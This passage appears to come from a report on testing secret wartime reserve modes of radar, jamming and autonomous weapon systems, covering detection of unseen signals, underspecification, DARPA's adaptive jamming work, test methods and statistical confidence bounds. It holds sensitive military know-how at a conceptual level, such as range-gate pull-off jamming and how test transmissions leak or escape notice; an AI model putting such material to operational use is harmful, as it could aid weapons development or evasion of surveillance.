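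The last column matters more for reserve modes. An enemy radar that switches to a reserve mode keeps the same hardware, so its hardware fingerprint might identify it even if the signal is new. But a frequency change of less than 1 per cent cut correct identification from 98.6 to 65.1 per cent, when guessing among three radars would give 33 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to frequency offsets that differed between most of the test frequencies.

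Performance can be worse when unseen types make up a larger part of the test. Mohammed, Li and colleagues tested their method on civilian signals from real equipment, using Wi-Fi signals and two public datasets, one of which contained aircraft transponder broadcasts. The method identified known devices with 89.9 per cent accuracy but detected only 64 per cent of unknown ones at an "openness" of 0.6. Openness is 0 when there are no unseen classes and rises as their number increases relative to known ones.

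None of these experiments used a real reserve mode. They show that detectors can catch many unseen signals, but the detection rates they measured cannot be assumed to hold against an enemy who chooses signals to avoid detection.

### A thousand signals

Suppose a receiver picks up 1,000 signals, 50 of them from unseen modes. A detector flags 80 per cent of the unseen signals and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the rest. It catches 40 unseen signals, misses 10, and wrongly flags 28 or 29 of the 950 known signals. It therefore raises about 69 flags, of which 40 are correct.

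The value of a flag changes greatly with the number of unseen signals, even though the detector stays the same.

| Unseen signals in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Known signals wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 12% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 28.5 | 58% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 15 | 96% |

The top row resembles peacetime, when new modes are rare and most flags are false. Crews who use such a detector for years have good reason to ignore its flags. If many enemy radars switch to reserve modes on the first day of a war, nearly all flags become correct, but the crews may still ignore them. Engineers could make the same mistake in software by raising the detector's threshold in peacetime to reduce false flags.

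The detector could also reach the 80 per cent figure while missing every signal from one mode. The 50 unseen signals might come from five modes, ten from each. If the detector misses signals at random, it will almost certainly catch some from every mode. If it misses signals because they resemble a known radar, the ten it misses may all come from one mode, and listening for longer will not help. A test report should therefore give the detection rate for each unseen mode as well as the average.

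### Acting on an unknown signal

A missed signal is the more dangerous error, because the system receives a wrong label with no sign of doubt attached. It may ignore a missile whose signal is labelled as a civilian weather radar, or attack a friendly aircraft or merchant ship whose signal is labelled as an enemy missile radar. An autonomous system should therefore compare the label with evidence from other sensors. If they show that a supposed weather radar is moving at 700 metres a second, the label is wrong and the system should treat the source as unknown.

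If the system wrongly flags a familiar missile radar as unknown, it may not use the jamming technique that would have worked. Designers can reduce this harm by having the system record the most similar known radar along with the flag. A jammer could then try the usual technique for that radar, while a weapon would need stronger evidence before firing.

Signals correctly flagged as unknown also need careful handling, because an unknown signal is not necessarily hostile. In the earlier example of thirty batteries whose library lacked a friendly pattern, a rule that treated unknown signals as hostile would make them fire on their own side.

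The safest responses are those the system can reverse, such as recording the signal, warning other units or moving away. The US defence company L3Harris (2026) describes a flight test in which uncrewed aircraft detected and analysed electromagnetic threats and rerouted other aircraft around them without human input. Rerouting aircraft by mistake wastes some fuel and time, but an enemy could exploit this behaviour by placing cheap transmitters in areas it wanted the aircraft to avoid.

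A rule against ever firing at the source of an unknown signal would also be a mistake in some situations, because it would protect any enemy with a new mode. A battery can still defend itself against an object on a collision course if its criteria for speed and path are narrower than Patriot's were in 2003.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A model can pass every available test and still behave unexpectedly in war because its training data fit more than one rule it could have learned. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) defines this problem, underspecification, as one in which models with similar test accuracy differ substantially on data unlike their training data. Even two models with the same design can differ in this way because training usually starts from random numbers.

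Suppose all the friendly radars in a training set transmit below 9,000 megahertz with pulses shorter than 10 microseconds, and all the hostile ones exceed both figures. One model learns to separate them by frequency and another by pulse length. Both score 100 per cent, so no test on peacetime signals could show which model to choose for wartime use. In war, friendly radars move to a withheld frequency of 9,300 megahertz but keep their short pulses. The first model labels them all hostile, while the second still makes no mistakes.

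This is a particular problem for a force that keeps a separate wartime model. It might use one model openly for years and use the same program to train another on secret signals. The two models may have learned different rules even if both score 97 per cent in the laboratory, but officials may still treat the years of open use as evidence that the secret model works.

The experiment by Xu and colleagues offers related evidence from radar, although it compared different designs whose scores were not equal. At the training frequency, a neural network scored 94.4 per cent and an older statistical method scored 88.3. At 15,800 megahertz, the older method did better, scoring 64.2 per cent against the network's 59.9. A force that chose between them by testing at the training frequency would have picked the one that did worse at 15,800 megahertz.

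Most recent work on underspecification comes from other fields. *Accounting for Underspecification* concerns medical imaging. It used simulations to show that variation between random starting points raises the amount of evidence needed before anyone can claim that one model is better than another. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction, lists three kinds of stress test that can reveal the problem. Each has an equivalent for radar:

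- **Subgroups:** measure accuracy separately for each region, frequency band and type of radar.
- **Changed conditions:** test on frequencies or pulse patterns that engineers left out of the training data.
- **Paired inputs:** change one property of a signal that should not matter, and see whether the label changes.

The third test would expose the frequency rule in the example if testers thought to vary the frequency of a friendly radar. Engineers could also train ten models from different starting points and compare their outputs. Disagreement among the models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because all ten may have learned the same wrong rule from the same data.

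### Countermeasures devised in action

Some electronic warfare systems are meant to go further and invent a response to a signal they have never met. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set out to do this for aircraft in its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC). Existing aircraft systems first had to identify a radar and then select a jamming technique that engineers had prepared for it, which works badly against a radar that can change its behaviour through software. DARPA wanted a system that would carry out four steps during a mission:

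1. isolate the unknown radar's signal from all the others
2. work out what threat the radar poses
3. create and transmit a signal to counter it
4. judge from the radar's visible behaviour whether the countermeasure worked

A sister programme, DARPA's *BLADE*, applied the same idea to enemy radio communications. In 2016 DARPA gave the defence company BAE Systems another $13.3 million for ARC, according to BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016). The company had already demonstrated ARC technology in a closed-loop laboratory test, in which the simulated radar could react to the jamming. Military Embedded Systems reports that BAE Systems next planned tests against the most advanced radars in the US inventory. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems to continue ARC work* (2016) lists fifth-generation fighters among the aircraft meant to receive ARC.

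Progress has since been slower than planned. Colonel Joshua Koslov, then commander of the US Air Force's spectrum warfare wing, told Breaking Defense (2023) that a box that reprogrammed itself was "pretty far away". Tests in 2026 came closer. Lockheed Martin reports that a machine-learning model on an F-35 resolved ambiguities between emitters in flight and put its own identification on the pilot's display. TWZ's *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (2026) calls such work a stepping stone towards systems that might adapt mid-mission. The L3Harris test included an automatic response, but it was only a change of route.

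These are manufacturers' accounts of demonstrations, and none describes an aircraft inventing a new jamming technique in combat. Classified systems may be more advanced. Organisation is also an obstacle. According to a US Army memo of January 2026, quoted by Defense News, fragmented equipment prevents the Army from "truly leveraging" machine learning in the spectrum. Karen Haigh, a specialist in the field, said on a podcast covered in JED's *FTCN Replay How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of EW* (2026) that institutional barriers were slowing adoption.

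Engineers can test a conventional withheld waveform before the war because it is already stored in a file, but an adaptive jammer may not create its wartime waveform until it meets the enemy's radar. Engineers also cannot try every possible response in advance. A jammer with 50 frequencies, 20 power levels, 100 pulse patterns and 30 timings has 3 million combinations, and trying one each second against a single radar would take about 35 days.

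Testers can instead test how the system learns. They could train it against some radars, hold others back, and measure how often and how quickly it finds a technique that works against the unfamiliar ones. The result depends on how well the test radars represent the enemy's. The EA-37B, the US Air Force's new jamming aircraft, flew its operational tests against "available threat representations", according to DOT&E.

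The fourth step of ARC needs separate tests, because the enemy controls the behaviour the jammer learns from. A radar crew could pretend to lose track of their target whenever the jammer used an ineffective technique, and the jammer would learn to prefer it. Engineers can simulate such deception and measure how long the jammer keeps using that technique.

Engineers can also test the limits placed on a jammer that learns. A separate program that does not learn could block any transmission above a set power or on the frequencies that friendly IFF uses. Engineers can check this program thoroughly before a war because it stays the same whatever the jammer learns. It can only enforce limits that somebody anticipated, so it would not prevent harm to a friendly receiver whose frequency nobody had listed.

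### Whether to let systems adapt on board

Speed is the main argument for adaptation. A speaker quoted in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* warned that a new emitter can be lethal in less than a minute, but the US Air Force aims to make emergency reprogramming changes in 24 hours. An aircraft may also be unable to send its recordings home. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that they will have poor connections or none in most future operations.

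Adaptation could also make secrecy easier to maintain. An enemy cannot steal a waveform that does not exist yet, though it could study the learning program if it captured a copy. A jammer that can respond to new signals also depends less on engineers having predicted them.

Paul Tilghman, who managed ARC at DARPA, argued in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* that electronic warfare suits autonomy because the software does not control a lethal system and can correct a bad decision almost immediately. This argument is good for a jammer that works alone, but weaker if the jammer shares its labels with a missile battery, because a correction made after a missile has hit is too late.

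A single jamming pod might also collect too few examples of an unfamiliar signal to learn from, according to Koslov, who told Breaking Defense that he preferred to send recordings to a large team in Florida. *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, from SwRI, a US research institute that develops such systems, states that methods that learn from raw waveforms are highly sensitive to differences in the environment and hardware. Something learned on one aircraft may therefore fail on another of the same type.

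Learning new signals can damage what a model already knows. *Continual Radar Intra-Pulse Modulation Recognition via Multiview Replay and Class-Balanced Classifier Fine-Tuning* describes an attempt to teach a model new kinds of radar signal while preserving its recognition of the old ones. If a weapon learned an enemy's new mode overnight but became worse at recognising friendly aircraft, the harm would outweigh the benefit, and its crew might not notice the decline.

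Skewed data makes this more likely. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) warns that a common method of adapting during use tends to reinforce whichever class dominates the incoming data, which on the first night of a war could be enemy missiles. The paper proposes adapting several different versions of the model together. In its image-recognition tests, the best variant of this approach improved average accuracy over an existing method by about 3 per cent when the data were noisy, but by only 1 to 2 per cent when the classes were badly unbalanced.

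A system may also adapt to a fault in its own equipment. If its receiver drifts by 20 megahertz, every radar appears to have changed frequency, and a model that adapted to this would misread the signals once a technician repaired the receiver. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same change in incoming data can come from the outside world or from an error in the system that processes it. Their method reproduces the change on data with known answers to estimate how it affects the model.

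For an autonomous weapon, the evidence supports letting the jamming adapt but not the engagement logic. The jammer could try new techniques within tested limits, while the model that identifies targets stayed fixed until engineers had retrained and tested it. The weapon would be unable to identify a new enemy mode for hours or days, and the force would have to rely on other sensors or on people until then. The two parts would also need separate labels, so that a guess good enough for choosing a jamming technique could not be used to justify firing.

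## Testing a withheld mode without revealing it

Engineers can test a fixed mode before a war, but the tests that most resemble war are usually the easiest for an opponent to observe. The table lists seven methods, roughly from the least realistic to the most.

| Method | What runs for real | Simulated or missing | Possible leaks | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code analysis and proof | Nothing; engineers reason about the program | Equipment, signals, people | Copies of the code | Errors in the specification, hardware faults |
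| Simulation | Some or all of the software | Equipment, signals, the enemy | Models and data files | Anything the models leave out |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Processors, often receivers | Movement, weather, the enemy | Files and recordings | Antenna, heat and vibration faults |
| Shielded chamber | The transmitter and antenna as well | Distance, movement, the enemy | Signals escaping through a bad seal | Effects of terrain and crowded frequencies |
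| Shadow running | Withheld logic on live signals | Any effect of its decisions | Files in captured equipment | Transmission faults, enemy reactions |
| Restricted range | The whole system in motion | Enemy equipment | Signals that satellites or ships pick up | Faults that only the real enemy or a large force would trigger |
| Live use with substitute settings | The whole system, its crews and other units | The secret values | The way the logic behaves | Faults that depend on the secret values |

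The order is only approximate. Shadow running uses real signals that no chamber can reproduce, but a chamber lets a jammer transmit.

### Proof and code analysis

Engineers can examine a program without running it. A software tool can trace every path that leads to the transmitter, or engineers can prove mathematically that the program meets a written specification. A proof can cover every permitted input at once. For the adaptive jammer described earlier, one proof that it never transmits on friendly identification frequencies would cover all 3 million of its settings.

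In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes a dispute over what such proofs establish. British defence researchers designed a microchip called VIPER in the 1980s and set out to prove that its detailed design matched its specification. The press called the chip mathematically perfect. Computer scientists from Cambridge and Austin, Texas, sharply criticised the claim of proof. A businessman who had licensed the technology sued the British government, but his company failed before a court could hear the case.

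Even a sound proof depends on what its specification includes. A proof of Patriot's clock routine could have succeeded and still missed the fault at Dhahran if it had treated a tenth of a second as an exact number.

### Simulation and the F-35

A simulation can test withheld software against hundreds of enemy radars without transmitting anything. The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), at a naval air station in Maryland, does this on a large scale. Pilots sit in cockpits and fly against simulated aircraft, missiles and radars, using a model called F-35-in-a-box that runs software equivalent to the real jet's.

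The Pentagon needed the JSE because its test ranges could not reproduce the combat conditions it expected. According to DOT&E's fiscal year 2023 assessment, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, open-air ranges lacked some modern threat systems. The director of DOT&E later wrote that these ranges also could not reproduce the high density of threats in the JSE scenarios.

A simulator has to pass three checks before its results count in an operational test. Verification establishes that the program matches its design. Validation compares the simulator's behaviour with real-world data, such as flight measurements. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is good enough for a particular use.

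The F-35's executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. The JSE still had 65 known deficiencies, which affected the aircraft model, the simulated battlespace, and models of enemy and friendly equipment. DOT&E reviewed the plans for working around them and decided the tests would be adequate.

Pilots then flew 64 trials:

- 11 in defence against enemy aircraft
- 22 in defence against cruise missiles
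- 31 combining attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences

They finished on 21 September, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre. DOT&E put the results in a classified report, so outsiders cannot judge how the aircraft performed.

The simulator was late. Open-air trials had ended in June 2021, and by September 2023 the US services' share of production had reached 628 aircraft. The simulated F-35 also ran 30S02-series software, although a much later version, 30R07, had reached squadrons in May 2022. The trials therefore gave only indirect evidence about the software many pilots were using.

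DOT&E's latest assessment, for fiscal year 2025, shows that the lag continues. The next trials will use a model of version 30R08. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2024 gave 2026 as the target for accrediting that model. The programme now plans to accredit it in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and to have both the Maryland site and a new one in Nevada accredited by the last quarter of that fiscal year. DOT&E considers it "unacceptable" that the programme has ordered only one further aircraft model after the release due in 2026.

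The real aircraft can also come to differ from the model. None of the services has measured the F-35's radar reflection in flight since the first round of operational tests. If its coatings have worn since then, a model that relies on the old measurements would make the aircraft seem harder to detect than it is.

A simulator used to test a reserve mode would need accreditation for the war configuration itself, because approval for peacetime software is little evidence that it can model a branch the software never enters in peacetime. Attackers could also discover the mode by breaking into the computers that store it. In fiscal 2024, testers began assessing whether attackers could break into the laboratory that produces the F-35's mission data.

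### Real equipment behind closed doors

Kuehne describes a hardware-in-the-loop laboratory at Johns Hopkins University where engineers tested the actual guidance section of a US Navy missile, including its response to abnormal conditions. These tests gave them more confidence in their simulations. They had to investigate separately whether the dome over the missile's infrared seeker would survive the heat of high-speed flight.

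Testers can do the same with a whole unit. DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report* describes a test in which testers fed simulated targets into live Patriot batteries, so that crews faced missile, cyber and electronic attacks at the same time. A force could use this method to run a war configuration at full load in secret. But if the simulated targets enter the system after the receiver, the antenna and receiver go untested.

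A jammer can transmit inside a shielded chamber, where metal walls keep its signals in and foam cones on the walls absorb reflections. Shielding of 100 decibels weakens a signal by a factor of ten billion. Suppose the jammer radiates 1 kilowatt at 10 gigahertz, and a listener a kilometre away has a dish that strengthens signals a thousandfold and a receiver with a bandwidth of 1 megahertz. The escaping signal would be about a seventh as strong as the receiver's thermal noise. If a damaged door seal reduced the shielding to 40 decibels, the signal would be more than 100,000 times stronger than the noise.

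Chambers are also too small for some measurements. An antenna's beam settles into its final shape at a distance of about 2*D*²/λ, where *D* is the antenna's width and λ is the wavelength. For a 20-centimetre antenna at 10 gigahertz, this is less than 3 metres. If a whole 15-metre aircraft reflects the signal, the distance is 15 kilometres. A chamber can therefore give good evidence about the antenna but much weaker evidence about how its signal combines with reflections from the aircraft.

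### Shadow running

A drone on a routine patrol can carry withheld logic alongside its usual program. Both receive the same live signals, but only the usual program controls the drone. If the drones patrol for a total of 2,000 hours and receive 40 signals an hour, the withheld logic makes 80,000 decisions. If 0.5 per cent of these differ from the usual program's decisions, specialists have 400 cases to examine. This comparison will miss cases where both programs make the same mistake.

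This method is less useful for a mode that must transmit to obtain its data. In the earlier radar example, a shadow copy would receive correct ranges from the peacetime radar and none of the false ones that the withheld pulse rate can produce. Engineers could subtract 50 kilometres from every range between 50 and 100 kilometres before passing it to the copy, but that would reproduce only a distortion they already knew about.

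Shadow running also can't show how an enemy would have reacted, because the copy's decisions have no effect. The biggest secrecy risk is losing the equipment. Iran captured a US RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011, and an enemy that captured a drone carrying a shadow copy could get the wartime files. A force can avoid this by recording signals on patrol and replaying them to the copy at home, but it would then learn less about whether the logic runs fast enough on the drone's own computer.

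### Open ranges, substitute settings and the F-117

On a restricted range, the whole system can move, transmit and respond to other equipment. After a Soviet-made SA-2 missile shot down a US Navy aircraft over North Vietnam in 1965, the Navy assembled a range with simulators of the Fan Song radars that guided such missiles. Williamson reports that the range was operating by July 1968 and was useful for testing jammers, warning receivers and tactics. Such simulators cannot reproduce an enemy mode that nobody has intercepted.

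Open-air transmissions are difficult to hide. An aircraft at 10,000 metres can be within radio line of sight of a receiver on flat ground about 410 kilometres away. At 100 metres, this distance falls to about 41 kilometres. Flying low does not hide the signal from a satellite overhead, so testers also have to schedule transmissions around satellite passes.

The F-117, the US Air Force's first stealth attack aircraft, is evidence that a force can rehearse a secret capability extensively. It first flew in June 1981, and a unit at Tonopah, a remote airfield in Nevada, was ready for operations in October 1983. Its pilots flew the F-117 only at night until the Pentagon disclosed it in November 1988. They also flew ordinary A-7 attack jets, which gave the unit a cover story. The Air Force therefore had an operational unit practicing for about five years before the public knew the aircraft existed.

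The secrecy had drawbacks. Two pilots died in night crashes before the disclosure, one in California, where the Air Force had to seal off the site. The unit also had few chances to practise with forces that did not know about the aircraft. An F-117's stealth comes largely from its shape and coating, so pilots could rehearse most of a mission without transmitting anything. A jamming mode would be much harder to rehearse on that scale, because every realistic flight would transmit the signals that were meant to stay secret.

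A force can avoid this by practising openly with the same code and substitute settings, but it can miss faults that depend on the secret values. For example, if a program stores the number of pulses in a burst in eight bits, the highest value it can hold is 255. A substitute setting of 200 would work for years, but a wartime setting of 300 could be stored as 44. A closed laboratory test with the real setting would find this fault without exposing the number.

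### Minuteman launches from working silos

By the mid-1960s the US Air Force had launched many Minuteman nuclear missiles from test sites in Florida and California, but none from the silos where missiles stood on alert. In November 1964, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara approved Project Long Life, a series of launches from these silos. According to Kirtland Air Force Base's *First Minuteman I launch*, the first missile carried only enough propellant for a seven-second flight.

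That launch succeeded. *Minuteman I Test* records three later attempts with a newer version of the missile, all of which failed.

| Date | Missile | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1965 | Minuteman IB | Ellsworth, South Dakota | Success |
| 19 October 1966 | Minuteman II | Grand Forks, North Dakota | Failure |
| Late October 1966 | Minuteman II | Grand Forks, North Dakota | Failure |
| 14 August 1968 | Minuteman II | Grand Forks, North Dakota | Failure |

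After the 1966 failures, Air Force Secretary Harold Brown wrote to a North Dakota senator. He said that an analysis of the failures "does not reduce our confidence in Minuteman II reliability", according to rvsn.ruzhany.info, a website about missile forces.

Brown may have been right, because engineers had modified the missiles for short flights, and a fault in the modifications would not affect a missile prepared for war. But if the modifications made the failures poor evidence about wartime launches, they also weakened the evidence from the 1965 success. Four attempts with two versions of a missile are too few to measure its reliability, but they show that successful launches at test sites did not guarantee success from a working silo.

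### How similar a test is to war

*Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) applies an argument MacKenzie made in 1989 about missile tests. Confidence in a weapon depends on a judgement that its tests are similar enough to its real use, and repeating the same test cannot settle that judgement. US long-range missiles flew from California to the Marshall Islands in tests, but in a nuclear war they would have flown over the Arctic, where small variations in gravity would affect them differently. Another hundred accurate flights to the Marshall Islands would not directly show how much this mattered.

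People may also judge similarity according to their interests. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes MacKenzie asking whether any sphere of technical fact is "genuinely insulated from politics and the clash of organizational interests".

Spinardi's own case is the US system for intercepting long-range missiles in space. In a typical flight test, the defenders knew what the target and its decoys were, and when and from where they would arrive. The target carried a satellite-navigation device or a radio beacon because no suitable radar could track its early flight unaided. The Pentagon's test director told Congress in 2000 that the interceptor could easily distinguish the warhead from the large balloon used as a decoy.

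Spinardi argues that public attention made these tests less demanding, because officials feared visible failures. A secret programme has no public audience, so its managers may be more willing to run tests that could fail. But they also lose the scrutiny of outside scientists, like those who criticised the decoys.

MacKenzie's argument is particularly troublesome for a reserve mode tested only in a chamber. Suppose a jammer defeats a simulated radar in all 500 chamber runs. To expect the same result in war, the jammer's owner must believe that the enemy's radar behaves like the simulated one, that ground reflections make little difference, that the jammer will not overheat in flight, and that no friendly transmitter will interfere. The runs test none of these beliefs, because they all took place under the same chamber conditions.

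Engineers can test some of these beliefs separately. They can measure ground reflections with an ordinary signal. They can also fly the jammer with its transmitter feeding a dummy load that absorbs the power, and record the jammer's temperature. They can then add the measurements to a model and use it to predict the results of new tests. If the predictions hold at different heights and speeds and over different terrain, engineers have more reason to trust the model in untested conditions.

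US engineers evaluated Safeguard, a missile-defence system of the 1970s, in a similar way. *Safeguard System Evaluation* explains that they relied heavily on simulations, which they validated with data from a test site on the Pacific island of Meck, a software centre in New Jersey and the operational sites. Early in George W. Bush's presidency, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, recommended testing Safeguard's successor with more realistic decoys, in a wider range of conditions and with defenders who did not know everything in advance.

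These methods give better grounds for judging that test conditions resemble war, but they don't remove the need for that judgement. No enemy ever attacked Safeguard, so nobody learned how well its simulations predicted its performance in war. Assumptions about the enemy's behaviour remain the weakest part of any such model, because the enemy can change its behaviour after the tests.

*The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, from the Federation of American Scientists, is more pessimistic. It argues that software becomes reliable only when people use it operationally and correct the errors that appear, and that a slight change in conditions can produce new errors. That claim seems too strong for a simple function such as a limit on transmitter power, which engineers can check for every possible input. It is more convincing for engagement logic that combines many sensors, because nobody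 can list all the situations that matter.

### US guidance and the CNAS findings

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, as revised in January 2023, requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software. It also calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. If a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again. In December 2024 the department issued one manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and another on validating the models and simulations that support operational tests.

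A force can partly meet the need for an adaptive opponent by having its own specialists play the enemy in a closed laboratory. Some of them should know how the reserve mode works, since a real enemy might find out. Others should work without that knowledge, because their first reactions would help show how much advantage surprise gives.

Test facilities have not kept up with these demands. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* calls for significant and sustained investment in facilities that can imitate threats based on new software, AI and electromagnetic techniques.

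CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, examines how the Pentagon tests AI and autonomous systems. Several of its recommendations would help with reserve modes:

- **Disclosure:** contracts should require developers to identify the parts of a system that use AI techniques with new safety or maintenance problems. Otherwise a learned model in a withheld branch could escape the attention of people who test only the peacetime system.
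- **Measures of success:** developers, testers and operators should keep revising these together, because a good technical score may not mean good performance in operations. A jammer might identify 97 per cent of radar signals correctly but respond too late to protect the aircraft.
- **Test safety:** rules should reflect the different risks of uncrewed systems. If a crash would endanger nobody, testers could try a drone's withheld mode in conditions too dangerous for a pilot.

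Other recommendations are harder to reconcile with secrecy because each would expose a reserve mode to more people. CNAS wants operators to work with developers from an early stage, testers to share case studies, and the Pentagon to provide common, validated simulation tools, which might include models of threats. An error in a common threat model could also affect many programmes, as an error in a shared threat library could affect thirty batteries.

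A force could resolve part of this conflict by sharing the tools but not the secret files. Engineers throughout the armed forces could use and correct the same model of radio reflections, while a small team ran the withheld waveform through it. CNAS also wants developers to consider early whether operators can understand what a system does. This matters especially for a withheld mode, because its operators will have little experience to help them recognise odd behaviour.

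### A test plan for one jammer mode

Suppose an autonomous drone carries a jammer that copies a tracking radar's pulses and sends them back slightly late. Each microsecond of delay makes the false echo appear 150 metres farther away. The jammer gradually increases the delay to draw the radar's range gate away from the drone. The technique is well known, but the force keeps secret how its wartime mode varies the rate of increase.

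Before each test, the force can decide what question the test should answer and which result would halt the work. It would take the settings for the closed tests from its inventory of the war configuration.

| Question | Test | Result that halts the work |
|---|---|---|
| Can the mode start in peacetime or transmit on a prohibited frequency? | Code analysis and proof | Any path that allows either |
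| Does the secret pattern draw radars away from the drone? | Simulation with 40 radar models | Failure against any of the ten most common |
| Does the real processor copy pulses quickly enough? | Hardware-in-the-loop test | A minimum delay above 0.2 microseconds, or 30 metres |
| Does the jammer overheat or blind the drone's own receiver? | Six hours at full power in a shielded chamber | A shutdown or a missed warning |
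| Does the logic choose the mode only for the right radars? | Shadow running on patrol | Choosing it for a friendly or civilian radar |
| Does jamming work in flight, above real terrain and near friendly radars? | Restricted range, with a substitute pattern | A large drop in success that engineers cannot explain |
| Can crews stop the mode while working with other units? | Open exercise, with a substitute pattern | Taking more than ten seconds to stop it |

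Engineers should run the substitute pattern through the closed tests as well. They can then compare the two patterns in the laboratory and see how much the substitute's performance changes in flight. Suppose the tests give these success rates:

| Pattern | Simulation | Hardware-in-the-loop | Chamber | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 92% | 90% | 88% | 71% |
| Secret | 95% | 93% | 91% | Not flown |

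If flight reduces both patterns' success by the same proportion, the secret pattern should work about 73 per cent of the time on the range (91 × 71/88), compared with 91 per cent in the chamber. Even the lower figure may be too high for war. A paper from the *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium* (1960) warned that multiplying measured values does not give a realistic success rate for operational conditions.

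The estimate also depends on why the substitute pattern did worse in flight. If engineers suspect ground reflections, they can fly the substitute over water, sand and forest, add the measured reflections to the signals in the hardware-in-the-loop test, and rerun both patterns. If the substitute's success rate then falls to about 71 per cent, they have probably found the cause, and the new result for the secret pattern is a better estimate than 73 per cent. If it stays near 90 per cent, something else went wrong in flight. The force would then have to keep looking for the cause, or fly the secret pattern on the range and accept the risk that someone records it.

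## How much confidence the tests justify

A wartime reserve mode can pass every planned test and still leave its owner unsure how often it will fail in war. Statistical analysis of the results can put an upper bound on its failure rate in conditions like those of the tests. Engineers need other arguments to show how well the results apply to war, and most of the uncertainty comes from this step.

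### Trials without a failure

Suppose a mode fails with probability *p* whenever a crew uses it. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who have seen *n* successes and no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became unlikely, which by convention means a chance of 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives

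*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>,

or about 3/*n* for more than 30 trials. Sixty clean trials therefore leave an upper bound of 4.9 per cent.

This is a 95 per cent confidence bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The probability that this particular system is better than the bound also depends on what people had reason to believe about it beforehand.

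| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 59 | 93 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 473 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Testers have to set the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before they start. If they plan 299 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, a mode that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

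In the earlier worked example, withholding a mode was worthwhile only if it worked at least 82 per cent of the time, which 16 clean trials would show. The example also gave the unrehearsed mode a 2 per cent risk of hitting friendly forces. Showing that the risk is no higher than that takes 149 clean trials, and showing that it is no higher than the rehearsed mode's 0.2 per cent takes 1,497. Each of these trials must include a friendly aircraft that the mode could have hit. Showing that a mode is safe therefore takes much more testing than showing that it works.

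Even a low bound on the error rate for a single decision can also allow a high chance of error over a whole raid. If a battery has to classify 400 objects and gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, it is almost certain to make at least one mistake. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is still 33 per cent.

Replaying one recording 500 times amounts to a single trial if the software gives the same answer each time. The jammer's 500 clean chamber runs would give a bound of 0.6 per cent only if they were independent, with each run varying such things as the radar's position, timing and noise.

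### What peacetime hours support

Suppose a battery has run for 20,000 hours in peacetime without a failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is then about one failure per 6,700 hours, but this applies only to code that ran. If the wartime branch never ran, the record is compatible with that branch failing every time. If engineers ran it for 12 hours in a laboratory without a failure, the upper bound for that branch is one failure every four hours.

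The peacetime record still supports confidence in the parts that both configurations share, such as the power supply, cooling, processor, operating system and launcher. That confidence extends only to loads and running times those parts have already handled, as Patriot's clock error at Dhahran showed. The record is also evidence that the wartime branch doesn't start by accident in peacetime.

Software reliability is always specific to a particular environment. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that engineers could not test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was for software.

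### Conditions missing from the tests

A system's operational profile is the range of conditions it meets in use and how often each occurs. Tests that cover every condition can still mislead if the proportions are wrong. Suppose a battery fails in 0.1 per cent of engagements with a single aircraft and 5 per cent of engagements with a large raid. If nine tests in ten use a single aircraft and the rest use a large raid, the failure rate in testing is 0.59 per cent. If nine in ten wartime engagements are with large raids and the rest are with single aircraft, the failure rate is 4.51 per cent.

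Some wartime conditions will be missing from the tests altogether, such as an enemy radar mode that nobody has intercepted. Let *w* be the share of wartime uses that fall in those conditions, and let *b* be the bound on failure in all the others. The tested conditions contribute at most (1 − *w*)*b* to the total failure rate. The tests give no information about the rest, so a cautious engineer assumes that the mode always fails there, which adds *w*. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same precaution: assume that the system fails whenever reality violates an assumption behind the analysis. The total bound is

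(1 − *w*)*b* + *w*.

With *b* at 1 per cent and *w* at 10 per cent, this comes to 0.9 + 10, or 10.9 per cent. Increasing the number of clean trials from 299 to 2,995 cuts *b* to 0.1 per cent but lowers the total only to 10.1 per cent, and more trials of the same kind cannot bring it below 10 per cent.

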